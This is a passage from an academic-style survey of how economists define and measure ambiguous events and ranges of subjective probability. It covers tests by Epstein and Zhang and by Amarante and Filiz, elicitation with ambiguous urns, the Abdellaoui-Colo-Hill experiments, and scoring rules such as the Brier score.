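Amarante and Filiz prove that, under maxmin, an event passes if and only if the person evaluates acts that are constant on the event, or on its complement, as if their priors had the three-part form, with $a$ equal to $b$ when the priors agree. They also prove that an event always fails if its range starts at zero and goes higher, or ends at one and starts lower. If $T$ might be impossible, a bad enough prize on its complement gives $T$ probability zero in the worst case, and the person stops caring what an act pays on $T$. With a better prize on the complement, they care again, so a tie between two acts turns into a preference.

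Amarante and Filiz defend the test with an example that amounts to a wheel marked from 0 to 1. A person thinks the wheel may be fair, may be loaded so that the pointer stops in the first third half the time, or may be somewhere in between. In every case, all points within the first third are equally likely, and so are all points beyond it. The first third passes the test, with a probability that ranges from 1/3 to 1/2.

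The first quarter fails the test. Suppose a person can bet on the stretch from 1/4 to 1/3 or on some stretch of length 1/10 beyond 1/3. If the first quarter pays nothing, the worst-case chances of winning are 8.3% and 7.5%, so the person takes the first bet. If the first quarter pays as well, the chances are 33.3% and 35%, so the person takes the second.

The defence is that a person with a single probability measure can rebuild all their beliefs from three things: the probability of $T$, their beliefs if $T$ occurs and their beliefs if it doesn't. This is still possible for the first third of the wheel, with a range in place of the probability, but not for the first quarter. Amarante and Filiz take "unambiguous" to mean that beliefs split cleanly in this way, and consider it minor whether the person has a number or a range for $T$ itself. This notion is coherent but of little use to an observer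 who wants to know whether the person has a number.

A better reply is that Epstein and Zhang propose their definition only for people who satisfy their axioms. The richness axiom requires every unambiguous event to split into smaller unambiguous events. In the urn with the coin, red does not split this way, because "red and heads" fails the test. The person is indifferent between betting on "red and tails" and on "blue and heads", each worth a tenth of the prize at worst. If "red and heads" pays too, the first bet becomes a bet on red, worth a fifth, and the second becomes a bet on heads, worth a half. The person now strictly prefers the second bet, and the test counts this change from indifference as a reversal. Had the person known that half the balls were red, both bets would have been worth a quarter before the change and a half after it.

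This suggests a second check for an observer who has a fair coin that the person considers unrelated to $T$. If $T$ passes, the observer can then test "$T$ and heads". If the person follows maxmin, then under Amarante and Filiz's assumptions this check catches every event that passes despite having a range, because such an event never contains a smaller event that passes.

### A known chance that fails

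*Definitions of Ambiguous Events and the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2011), by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, describes an error in the other direction, in which the test can confuse a changing attitude to ambiguity with the ambiguity of an event. For example, an urn holds 100 balls, of which 25 are red, 25 are white and 50 are blue or green in an unknown proportion. A person values each act by taking a weighted average of its average payment in the best case and in the worst case. The weight on the best case grows with the value of the act, so an act worth $60 gets a weight of 0.6 and an act worth $30 gets a weight of 0.3. This person therefore likes ambiguity when the act is worth a lot and dislikes it when the act is worth little.

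The observer offers $60 on either blue or white and $40 on the other two non-red colours, and varies the payment on red.

| Payment on red | $60 on blue: worst and best average | Value | $60 on white: value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $52.50 and $62.50 | $58.33 | $57.50 |
| $10 | $32.50 and $42.50 | $36.11 | $37.50 |

When red pays $90, the person puts the $60 on blue, and when red pays $10, they put it on white. Red therefore fails the test and is classed as ambiguous, although the person knows that exactly a quarter of the balls are red. Their choice changed because the payment on red affected how they feel about the uncertainty over blue and green.

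Epstein and Zhang's supporters could exclude such people, much as the definition already excludes those who violate P3. A person's attitude is constant if adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of two acts never changes which one they prefer. People who follow maxmin have a constant attitude. If all of a person's priors agree on the probability of $T$, changing the prize on $T$ adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts on every prior, as it did for red in Ellsberg's urn. This cannot reverse the choice of someone who has a constant attitude and judges acts only by these expected utilities. But the restriction moves the definition further from its aim of working for any model of choice, and it may exclude many people, since attitudes differed from bet to bet in the experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi reviewed.

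### How far the corrections reach

Kopylov's correction concerns the collection of events that pass the test, and leaves open whether the test is right about any one of them. He shows that the definition by itself guarantees that this collection is a mosaic, the looser structure he uses in place of a λ-system.

The proof changes prizes one event at a time. Suppose that the events $S_1, \dots, S_m$ all pass and together divide up the state space. To change the prize on "$S_1$ or $S_2$", the observer changes it on $S_1$ and then on $S_2$, and neither step can reverse a choice, because both events pass. To change the prize on the complement, the observer works through $S_3$ to $S_m$ in the same way. This last step requires the rest of the state space to divide into events that pass. For Kopylov's person with three colours it doesn't, because only blue is left after green and red, and blue fails.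 This part of the argument doesn't use maxmin or any other model, so it holds very generally.

Amarante and Filiz's results are narrower. They apply only to people who follow maxmin, and only if the priors agree on enough events to include one of every probability from 0 to 1. A coin that the person can toss without limit, and that is fair under every prior, would provide such events. In that setting, only events that pass the test with a range of probabilities conflict with the richness axiom, because events on which the priors agree can always be split into smaller ones of the same kind.

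The result can fail without that supply of agreed events, as an example from Epstein and Zhang shows. In it, a person has a probability $p$ for every event but values a bet on it at only $p^2$ of the prize. A bet on either side of a fair coin is worth a quarter of the prize to them. Every event passes the test because this person ranks all acts by probabilities. But maxmin describes the same choices equally well, using a set of priors in which the chance of heads ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. In that set, only certain or impossible events have an agreed probability. So almost none of the events that pass have an agreed probability, even though they can be split without limit.

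Epstein and Zhang also found conditions that rule this out. They work with Choquet expected utility, David Schmeidler's model in which the weights a person puts on an event and on its complement need not add up to one. They assume that the weights are continuous, that the events that pass the test can be finely divided, and that each event's weight is the lowest probability it receives in a set of priors. If there is also at least one event, neither certain nor impossible, whose weight adds up to one with that of its complement, then the events that pass are exactly those to which all the priors give the same probability. A single coin toss would meet this last condition if the person valued a bet on either side at half the prize.

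### Stricter tests

Zhang's earlier test also changes the prize on $T$ and looks for a reversal, but it allows any two acts on the complement, while Epstein and Zhang allow only a swap of two prizes. It therefore passes fewer events but supports a stronger theorem. Kopylov proved that, given suitable axioms, a person maximises expected utility on acts built from the events that pass Zhang's test, whereas Epstein and Zhang's test gives only probabilistic sophistication. Zhang's test can still pass an event whose probability is a range. Nehring's event passes it by the same three-step argument, and in the setting that Amarante and Filiz study, the two tests pass the same events.

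In 2002 Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci proposed a definition of ambiguity that starts with people's attitudes and uses them to identify ambiguous events. According to Epstein and Zhang, they hold that a comparison clearly involves risk alone only if both bets are on the same event and differ in their stakes. They attribute whatever such comparisons leave unexplained to ambiguity. On this view, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility faces some ambiguity.

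The disagreement shows up with the person who squares probabilities, who multiplies each step up in utility by the square of the chance of getting at least that far. Suppose this person's utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for Allais's middling prize, and 2 for the prize five times as large. The first act, which gives the middling prize for certain, is worth 1. The second, with a 99% chance of at least the middling prize and a 10% chance of the larger one, is worth $0.99^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.9901$, so they choose the first. When tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, the first act is worth $0.11^2 = 0.0121$ and the second $2 \times 0.10^2 = 0.02$, so they choose the second. Ghirardato and Marinacci would conclude that the tickets are ambiguous for this person, even though the person knows that there are 100 tickets and that each is equally likely.

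Epstein and Zhang object that this fails to separate Allais's problem from Ellsberg's, and gives ambiguity too large a role. They concede that their own view assumes people treat events to which they attach probabilities just as they would treat a lottery with published odds. But a person might make Allais's choices because they don't believe what the experimenter told them about the tickets, in which case ambiguity would be part of the explanation. A second objection is that Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition covers only people who are always averse to ambiguity or always attracted to it, so it doesn't apply to the person whose attitude changed with the payment on red.

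### Agreement among the priors

For Nehring and for Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Marinacci, an event is unambiguous only if every probability measure the person entertains gives it the same value. This agreement definition gets Nehring's example right by construction, because it classifies an event with a range from 20% to 80% as ambiguous.

The definition refers to priors, but Amarante and Filiz also quote a counterpart in terms of choices. Suppose a person finds two acts equally good, and each is averaged, outcome by outcome in utility, with the same bet on $T$. If $T$ is unambiguous, the two averages must also be equally good. The cautious person at the two-colour urn finds a sure fifth of the prize as good as a bet on blue. Averaging the sure fifth half-and-half with a bet on red gives an act still worth a fifth, while averaging the bet on blue with the bet on red gives half the prize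 whatever the colour. Red is therefore ambiguous, because the bet on red hedges the bet on blue but not the sure fifth.

This seems to detect ambiguity with only two colours, where Epstein and Zhang saw no behaviour that could reveal it. But the gloomy person who is sure of an even mix makes the same choices, so the hedging test classifies red as ambiguous for them too. It does the same for the person who squares probabilities. An observer who takes the maxmin priors at face value would attribute to that person a range from 1/4 to 3/4 for a coin they know to be fair. The agreement definition depends on the set of priors used, and a set inferred from choices may reflect caution as well as belief.

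### A yardstick of known chances

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, try to keep beliefs and attitude apart. One of their illustrations is a manager who asks several experts for the probability that a venture will succeed, gets different answers, and has a view about how credible each expert is. The manager works out the expected utility of an act under each expert's measure $\pi_j$, transforms it with a function $\phi$, and averages the results using the credibility weights $\mu_j$:

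$$V(f) = \sum_j \mu_j\,\phi\big(E_{\pi_j}[u(f)]\big).$$

The measures and weights represent the manager's information, and the curvature of $\phi$ represents their attitude to ambiguity. If $\phi$ is concave, they dislike acts whose expected utility depends on which expert is right. If $\phi$ is a straight line, they behave as if they had averaged the experts' probabilities.

Their definition of ambiguity compares an event with a rich set of events whose chances the person knows. The event is unambiguous if a bet on it is as good as a bet with some known chance of winning, and a bet against it is as good as a bet with the complementary chance. Suppose that two equally credible experts give the venture 20% and 60%, and that $\phi(x) = -e^{-5x}$, with the prize worth 1. A bet on success is then as good as a 31.3% chance of the prize, and a bet on failure is as good as a 51.3% chance. These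 add up to 82.6% rather than 100%, so success is ambiguous.

Success passes Epstein and Zhang's test if the experts disagree only about the chance of success and agree on how likely everything else is given success or given failure. Klibanoff and colleagues give such an example. The reasoning is the same as for Nehring's example, because the prize on success never affects which act does better given failure.

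Unless a person is neutral to ambiguity, an event in the smooth model is unambiguous by this definition exactly when all the measures that carry weight give it the same probability. For a neutral person, every event counts as unambiguous, however much the experts disagree. The later paper adds that Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition classifies events the same way in this model, because the model allows no Allais-type choices over known chances.

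Klibanoff and colleagues' method needs a rich set of events with known chances as a yardstick. They point out that Epstein and Zhang could not use it, because Epstein and Zhang wanted a test that an observer could also apply where there may be no such set. The objection has little force where a coin or a wheel is available.

### Two urns

All these definitions agree that betting consistently within one source of uncertainty does not make the source unambiguous. For example, two urns each hold 100 red, blue, green and white balls. A person who follows maxmin knows that the first urn has 25 of each colour. They are sure only that in the second, any one colour makes up at least 1/16 of the balls, any two at least 1/4 and any three at least 9/16.

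An observer who sees only bets on the second urn will find no sign of ambiguity. The person treats the four colours alike and ranks every act by how many colours yield each payoff, as would someone who gives each colour a probability of one quarter. The ambiguity appears when the observer compares bets on the two urns. The person values a bet on "red or blue" at half the prize if the ball comes from the first urn, but at a quarter of the prize if it comes from the second.

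Epstein and Zhang's test detects the difference using bets on both urns. Let $T$ be "red or blue from the second urn". Bet $A$ wins if the second urn gives green or white and the first gives red. Bet $B$ wins if the second urn gives green and the first gives any colour but red.

| Prize on $T$ | Bet on $A$, worst case | Bet on $B$, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.25% | 4.69% |
| The full prize | 43.75% | 48.44% |

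The preference reverses, so $T$ fails, while every event that concerns only the first urn passes. Epstein and Zhang used a more general two-urn example with the same outcome to show that an observer who skips the definition can't avoid the problem by combining the urns. Counting the events of both urns would make the second urn unambiguous, and counting only the events they have in common would leave only acts that pay the same whatever happens. They also conclude that an event's status depends on what the observer can see. All of the second urn's events are unambiguous to someone who can watch only bets on that urn.

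The table compares the verdicts of the five definitions, assuming the observer also has a coin or wheel as a yardstick. For the agreement definition, it uses the maxmin set of priors wherever maxmin describes the person's choices.

| Event, and the person betting | Epstein and Zhang | Zhang | Ghirardato and Marinacci | Agreement | Klibanoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green in Ellsberg's urn; maxmin | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
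| Red in the two-colour urn, 20% to 80%; maxmin | Unambiguous | Unambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Red, known to be 25%; attitude changes with the stakes | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | No verdict | Unambiguous | Unambiguous |
| Tickets 12 to 100; squares probabilities | Unambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
| Red or blue from the second of two urns; maxmin | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

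## Measuring a person's probability or range from bets

The tests described so far can show that an event is ambiguous for someone, but they do not measure where that person's range lies or how wide it is. To measure this, experimenters compare the person's bets on the event with bets on an urn whose contents they control.

### Matching probabilities

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a river will flood a town next year. An experimenter offers them a choice between two bets with the same prize. They win the first if the river floods the town, and the second if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red. The forecaster knows what share of the balls are red. If none are, they choose the flood bet, and if all are, they choose the urn bet. At some share in between, they are indifferent between the two bets, and that share is their matching probability for a flood.

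Both bets pay the same prize, so how much the forecaster values money doesn't affect which bet they prefer. If they have a single probability for the flood and treat it like a published chance, the matching probability equals their probability for the flood. This holds even for someone who squares probabilities when valuing bets, because they square both probabilities.

It does not hold for someone with a range. Under α-maxmin, the matching probability of an event $E$ is

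$$m(E) = \alpha\,\underline{p} + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{p}.$$

Suppose the forecaster's range for a flood is 1% to 30%, and α is 0.8. The matching probability for a flood is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. The range for no flood is 70% to 99%, so its matching probability is 75.8%. A colleague has a range of 6.8% to 24.2% for a flood and looks only at the worst case, so α is 1. The colleague has the same two matching probabilities, even though only the forecaster thinks the chance of a flood could be as high as 30%. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, point out that the answers give only two equations for three unknowns: the two ends of the range and α.

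The two answers still narrow things down. Subtracting one equation from the other removes α and leaves the midpoint of the range:

$$\frac{\underline{p}+\overline{p}}{2} = \frac{1 + m(E) - m(E^c)}{2}.$$

For both forecasters this is 15.5%. Adding the equations gives a relation that Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, prove in a more general form:

$$1 - m(E) - m(E^c) = (2\alpha-1)(\overline{p}-\underline{p}).$$

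The two matching probabilities fall 17.4 points short of 100%. That could be a range 29 points wide multiplied by 0.6, or one 17.4 points wide multiplied by 1. Since a probability can't be negative and α can't exceed 1, the widest possible range is 0% to 31% and the narrowest is 6.8% to 24.2%. An observer who asked only about the flood might take 6.8% for the forecaster's belief, when it is less than half the range's midpoint of 15.5%.

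### An urn with a range of its own

In these comparisons, the forecaster's dislike of ambiguity makes only the river bet less attractive, because the urn is not ambiguous. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill make the urn ambiguous too, drawing on earlier theoretical work by Hill. Their urn holds only red and blue balls, and the experimenter discloses only that at least a share $r$ are red and at least a share $b$ are blue. The chance of drawing red can then be anything from $r$ to $1-b$, and the chance of drawing blue anything from $b$ to $1-r$.

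The experimenter looks for an urn that makes the person indifferent twice over, between betting on the flood and on red, and between betting against the flood and on blue. Under α-maxmin, this means that

$$\alpha r + (1-\alpha)(1-b) = \alpha\underline{p} + (1-\alpha)\overline{p}$$

$$\alpha b + (1-\alpha)(1-r) = \alpha(1-\overline{p}) + (1-\alpha)(1-\underline{p}).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $r + (1-b) = \underline{p} + \overline{p}$, so the urn's range and the person's have the same midpoint. Adding the two equations and simplifying gives

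$$(2\alpha-1)(1-b-r) = (2\alpha-1)(\overline{p}-\underline{p}).$$

Unless α is one half, the factor $2\alpha-1$ cancels, so the two ranges also have the same width. Therefore $r = \underline{p}$ and $1-b = \overline{p}$, and the experimenter can work out the person's range from the urn without knowing α.

For the first forecaster, the matching urn has 100 balls, of which at least 1 is red, at least 70 are blue and 29 could be either. This urn alone is enough to tell the forecaster from the colleague, who would rather bet on the river than on either colour. In the worst case, the colleague values a bet on red at 1% and the corresponding river bet at 6.8%, and a bet on blue at 70% and the opposite river bet at 75.8%.

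An experimenter can use the same principle to search for the urn whose range matches a person's. If α is above one half, the urn's range contains the person's when they prefer the event to the urn both for betting on it and for betting against it, and lies inside the person's when they prefer the urn for both bets.

The method works only if α differs from one half. Someone who weights the best and worst cases equally is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on any urn whose range has the same midpoint as their own, so their choices don't reveal how wide their range is. Epstein and Zhang's test has the same limitation.

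The method also needs α to be the same for the river and the urn. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill defend this by comparing α to a taste, since economists routinely use one utility function for a person's choices under both known and unknown chances. Baillon and colleagues expect attitudes to ambiguity to vary with the source of uncertainty. If they do vary, the measured midpoint is still correct but the width is not. For example, a forecaster with a range of 1% to 30% whose α is 0.8 for rivers and 0.9 for urns would be matched to an urn with a range of 4.6% to 26.4%. *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that people are less averse to ambiguity in areas where they feel competent. If so, the method would make experts' ranges in their own fields look narrower than they are.

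Other departures from the model cause less error. People often distort known chances, and if they distort the ends of a range in a similar way before weighing them, the urn with the right range still matches.

### Three experiments

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill tried the method on 233 students in France, who received €10 for taking part and a chance of winning €20 on one of their choices. In one experiment, 101 students bet on the colour of a chip from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips. They knew only the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws from each bag, of which half or a quarter had been green.

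For each event, a student first made as many as 12 pairs of choices between the event and various urns. The software then showed the resulting range on a slider with two handles, and the student could review the choices it implied and change them before confirming. When the search had trouble finding an urn, it moved towards urns of known composition, so its errors should make people look more precise than they are. Students who ended up with an urn bet counted out the guaranteed balls themselves and took the rest from urns of unknown composition.

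Each student gave ranges for three bags through bets, and simply stated ranges for another three.

| Earlier draws | Median width from bets | Median width as stated |
|---|---|---|
| 4, half green | 64 points | 50 points |
| 20, half green | 48 points | 50 points |
| 100, half green | 10 points | 50 points |
| 4, a quarter green | 48 points | 50 points |
| 20, a quarter green | 33 points | 50 points |
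| 100, a quarter green | 10 points | 27 points |

The ranges from bets narrow as evidence accumulates. For bags where half the draws were green, 49 of 51 students had a wider range after 4 draws than after 100, and for the other bags 45 of 50 did. The ranges are also sensibly placed. In 80% of cases, the student's range contained the probability that a Bayesian would reach after starting out thinking all compositions equally likely. In the remaining cases, that probability was less than 6 points outside the range on average.

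The other two experiments used events outside the laboratory. In one, 80 students bet on the minimum temperature in Paris and Sydney on a random day from the previous November to March. In the other, 52 business school students bet on a random candidate's marks in two entrance exams they had sat themselves. One exam was in maths, and the other was a text summary, whose marking candidates consider less predictable. The typical student's ranges averaged 23 points wide for Paris, 28 for Sydney, 9 for maths and 14 for the summary. Of the 52 business school students, 35 had wider ranges for the summary than for maths. The difference between the cities was not statistically significant.

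Nearly every student had a range for at least one event. The average width of a student's ranges was above zero for 99 of the 101 students who bet on chips, 79 of the 80 who bet on temperatures and all 52 who bet on marks. For each source, at most about 5% of students gave a single probability for every event.

The students in the temperature experiment also gave ordinary matching probabilities for Paris. Since the range was already known, α was the only unknown, and its median was 0.80. The first forecaster's attitude is therefore typical, at least among Paris students.

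Some students in the temperature experiment gave incoherent answers. They gave a lower probability to a temperature of at most 5°C than to one of at most 2°C, although any temperature of at most 2°C is also at most 5°C. Such errors were about as common with ordinary matching probabilities, so the ambiguous urns do not seem to be the cause. They were rare in the exam experiment, where students could review all their answers for an exam on one screen.

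Someone could exploit the payment rule by reporting a false range to influence which choices might count for payment. Under α-maxmin, this strategy leads to reports of exactly 0%, exactly 100% or the full range from 0% to 100%. Only one student gave such answers for more than half of the events.

### Ranges that people simply state

Asking people for a range is much quicker than offering them a dozen pairs of bets. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill conclude that stated ranges are a fair substitute in aggregate, though too wide when there is plenty of evidence. That may be too favourable, because the stated ranges barely varied with the evidence. Their median width was 50 points for five of the six bags, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval after 100 draws, half of them green, is about 20 points wide. The two methods agree fairly well for small samples, but this could be a coincidence if people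 tend to state a range of 50 points whatever the evidence.

Stated ranges were also only a rough guide to whose beliefs were more imprecise. The correlation between students' average range widths under the two methods was 0.23. That may be good enough for a survey that compares groups, but not for interpreting one expert's range.

For some events, however, researchers can practically get only stated ranges. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked older Americans in a large national survey about their chances of developing dementia and of needing long-term care. Respondents first gave a percentage, then said whether they meant it exactly or had rounded or approximated. Those who had rounded or approximated could then give either an exact figure or a range.

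Nearly half of the respondents had a range for dementia, and about as many had one for entering a nursing home or buying care insurance. With only their first answers, these respondents would all have appeared to have single probabilities. The first answers were also too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones, compared with the later answers.

Far fewer people gave ranges for their care needs when the survey told them to suppose that they would, or would not, develop dementia. Much of their uncertainty about care evidently came from not knowing whether they would develop dementia. Similarly, an expert who gives a wide range for an outcome may have fairly precise views about what would follow from each of its possible causes. Giustinelli and colleagues also show that failing to account for ranges and rounding can distort predictions of who will buy insurance.

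None of these respondents stood to gain from an honest answer. Such an incentive is hard to create because no continuous scoring rule strictly rewards honest reports of ranges. Bets can reward honesty, but only for events that the experimenter can settle and pay out on.

### Methods that assume a single probability

An experimenter can avoid using ambiguous urns by collecting more matching probabilities and making an assumption about the person's priors. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) divide the possibilities into three events and find a matching probability for each event and each pair of events. The table applies this method to the first forecaster, with α = 0.8.

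| Event | Range | Match for the event | Match for the other two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1% to 30% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| High water but no flood | 30% to 59% | 35.8% | 46.8% |
| Neither | 40% to 69% | 45.8% | 36.8% |

Someone with a single probability for each event would have matches that average one third for the single events and two thirds for the pairs, whatever those probabilities were. The experimenter can therefore measure departures from this pattern without knowing what the person believes. If $m_s$ is the average match for single events and $m_c$ the average for pairs, the two indices are

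$$b = 1 - m_c - m_s, \qquad a = 3\left[\tfrac{1}{3} - (m_c - m_s)\right].$$

The index $b$ measures aversion to ambiguity. The forecaster's averages are 29.5% and 53.1%, so $b$ is 0.174. The index $a$ measures insensitivity, or how little the matches change as events become more likely. The averages are 23.7 points apart rather than 33.3, a gap 29% too small, so $a$ is 0.29.

That equals the width of the forecaster's ranges, because every prior in this example puts a weight of 71% on the same baseline probability measure and the remaining 29% on any measure. With priors of this special form, every event that is neither certain nor impossible has a range of width $a$. The value of α is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+b/a)$, which is 0.8 here. We can use $a$, α and the match of 6.8% for a flood to recover the range of 1% to 30% from bets against known chances alone.

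Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill object that the baseline brings back the single probability measure that people with ranges supposedly lack. They also found that widths differed from event to event in both exams, which priors of this form don't allow. They found no such differences for the temperatures, where the indices gave an α of 0.82, close to their own estimate. So the shortcut can work, but it is hard to know when without measuring ranges some other way.

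The index $a$ can miss wide ranges entirely, as it does for the cautious person at Ellsberg's urn. Of the 90 balls, 30 are red, 10 to 50 are blue and the rest are green. Maxmin gives matching probabilities of 30/90 for red and 10/90 each for blue and green. For pairs, it gives 60/90 for blue or green and 40/90 for each pair that includes red. The average for pairs exceeds the average for single colors by exactly 1/3, so $a$ is zero, although the ranges for blue and green are each 44 percentage points wide. But the index $b$ is 0.296, which equals the average width of the three ranges, as it should for someone whose α is 1.

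Baillon and colleagues extended the indices to other collections of events, which they call belief hedges. Each state must belong to exactly half of the events, and the events containing it must have the same total size as those containing any other state. People's beliefs then cancel out, as they do with three events. The simplest general design uses every basic event and its complement. Baillon and colleagues advise against events with underlying probabilities below 5% or above 95%, because people respond erratically to very unlikely events. The forecaster's baseline probability of a flood is about 1.4%, so this advice would exclude a flood and many other rare disasters.

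Insensitivity may come from too little thought as well as too little evidence. The 2018 paper reports that time pressure made people more insensitive but not more averse to ambiguity. This suggests that $a$ and $b$ measure different things, and that $a$ depends partly on how much thought a person has given to the question. A wide range inferred from $a$ might therefore narrow with more thought, even without new data.

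Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues go further and assume that a person has one probability measure $P$, and that attitudes affect how the person values a bet on an event $E$ only through an increasing function $f$ applied to $P(E)$. If the person finds two bets with the same prize equally good, $f$ has the same value for both events, so the person must consider them equally likely. Researchers can therefore measure beliefs without using events whose chances are known.

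In one experiment, 82 students answered questions about the temperature in Rotterdam and New York at 2 p.m. on 15 January 2013, about a month ahead. One question found the temperature at which a student considered bets on "colder" and "warmer" equally good, which is the median of the student's beliefs. Two more questions divided the temperatures below freezing, and those above it, into equally attractive halves, so half of the total probability must lie between the two dividing points. For Rotterdam, the average median was 2.6°C and the dividing points were −3.7°C and 4.9°C. A smooth curve fitted to the three answers came close to the temperatures of the previous 50 years, though it was a little low for Rotterdam, perhaps because recent winters there had been cold. Response errors were about a third as large as in questions that compared bets with sure amounts or with other bets of differing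 stakes.

These results show that people's bets can contain good information even if they dislike ambiguity, but not that the students had a single probability for each temperature. Someone who follows maxmin and thinks a two-colour urn is 20% to 80% red is indifferent between betting on red and on blue, so this method would assign red a probability of one half. As the case of the two urns showed, consistent bets within one source of uncertainty do not rule out ambiguity about it. Under α-maxmin, indifference between an event and its complement shows only that the midpoint of the event's probability range is one half.

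### People who cannot rank the bets

The methods based on bets all assume that a person can rank any two bets. Someone who follows the unanimity rule often can't, because they prefer one bet to another only if it does at least as well on every prior. The first forecaster would rather bet on the flood than on a known chance below 1%, and would rather bet on a known chance above 30% than on the flood, but couldn't rank the two bets for known chances in between. Under α-maxmin, the same forecaster would switch from the flood to the known chance at 6.8%.

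In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) let 218 students in Toronto report a range of points at which they would switch between a bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. In each of 12 rounds, the students could bet on which of two shapes was larger, and they could see the shapes in every round but the first. For each shape, they reported the range of lottery chances at which they would not clearly choose either option. A computer then drew a chance at random. The student got the lottery if the chance was above the range and the bet if it was below, while a coin toss decided between them if it was inside. The students also chose directly between bets on the two shapes, and could mix those bets in any proportion.

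In 53% of rounds, the answers fitted expected utility with a single probability. In 41%, students reported a range for at least one shape, and the ranges in these rounds averaged about 27 points wide. People who follow maxmin or α-maxmin should never report a range here, since they gain nothing from tossing a coin between a bet and a lottery.

Some models with multiple priors allow for such a gain, so Halevy and colleagues derived a test that covers a broad class of them. In these models, the upper ends of the ranges for the two shapes cannot add up to more than 100%. Someone willing to mix a bet with a lottery at the top of the range must value half of the bet at least as much as half of that lottery. Half a bet on each shape gives a sure 50% chance of winning, because one shape must be larger. If the person likes mixtures at least as much as their parts, that 50% chance must be worth at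 least as much as half of each lottery together, which limits the sum of the two lotteries' chances to 100%. The students' upper ends added up to 126% on average. Their choices conflicted with every model in this class in about 90% of the rounds with a range. Even a much looser class, which requires little more than that people can rank all the options and like mixing, failed in 43% of those rounds.

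The unanimity rule did better. If someone's range for one shape is $[a,b]$, the rule predicts a range of $[1-b,1-a]$ for the other, so the four endpoints should average 50%. In about half of the rounds with a range, the average was between 49% and 51%. Halevy and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test any particular theory of this kind.

Two of the rounds help distinguish being unable to compare the bets from finding them equally good. One showed two squares and the other two rectangles, with nearly the same areas in both rounds. Students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. But half of them gave exactly 50% for both squares, while only 18% did so for the rectangles. Students gave at least one range in 32% of answers about squares and 54% of answers about rectangles. Comparing rectangles requires combining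 two side lengths, which seems to more often leave people unable to rank them.

Ambiguous urns are harder to use with someone who follows the unanimity rule. Such a person doesn't rank the flood against drawing red from an urn with the same range, because the flood might be more or less likely than red. If the experimenter insists on a choice, the result depends on how the person picks when they have no preference, so the resulting urn may not show their range. This person also has no attitude to ambiguity that the urns need to cancel out, because the range of their switching points is already their range of probabilities. An observer can check for this by also asking about no flood, since someone who reports 1% to 30% for a flood should report 70% to 99% for no flood.

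## Scoring precise forecasts and ranges

Finding one person's range through bets can take a dozen choices per event, so most forecasting projects ask for a number and grade it later. The grade encourages honesty only if forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule is meant to achieve this with a penalty that depends only on the forecast and whether the event happens.

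### Why it pays to say 7%

The best-known rule is the Brier score. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 7% costs 0.93², or 0.8649, if the event happens and 0.07², or 0.0049, if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$ therefore expects a penalty of

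$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if they report $p$ and positive otherwise, so someone who believes 7% minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 7%. A rule is proper if reporting one's actual probability minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper, but a penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't even proper.

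| Report by someone who believes 7% | Expected squared distance | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0700 | 0.0700 |
| 1% | 0.0687 | 0.0786 |
| 7% | 0.0651 | 0.1302 |
| 30% | 0.1180 | 0.3280 |

The statistician Bruno de Finetti preferred scoring rules to bets because a scoring rule involves no opponent, while someone betting against a better-informed opponent has reason to misstate their probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, illustrate this with a bookmaker who must post one price for a bet and let a gambler choose which side to take. If the bookmaker suspects that the gambler knows the answer, the best price is 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the bookmaker's own probability. Separate prices for buying and selling are even less informative, because the bookmaker can avoid any loss by offering to buy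 at 0 and sell at 1.

All this assumes that the forecaster has a single probability. Take the forecaster from the last section, whose range for a flood is 1% to 30%, and suppose they follow maxmin. Schervish and colleagues' results imply that under the Brier score this person reports 30%, the point in the range nearest to 50%. Someone with a range of 25% to 30% would also report 30%, as would someone whose single probability is 30%, so a reader can't tell from the report which of these beliefs the forecaster holds.

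### Why a range is harder to reward

Forecasters could instead report ranges, and one way to score these afterwards is to check whether they are calibrated. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. For example, a hundred forecasts of 1% to 30% pass if between 1 and 30 of the events happen. But a forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" passes whatever happens, so a useful score must also reward narrow ranges.

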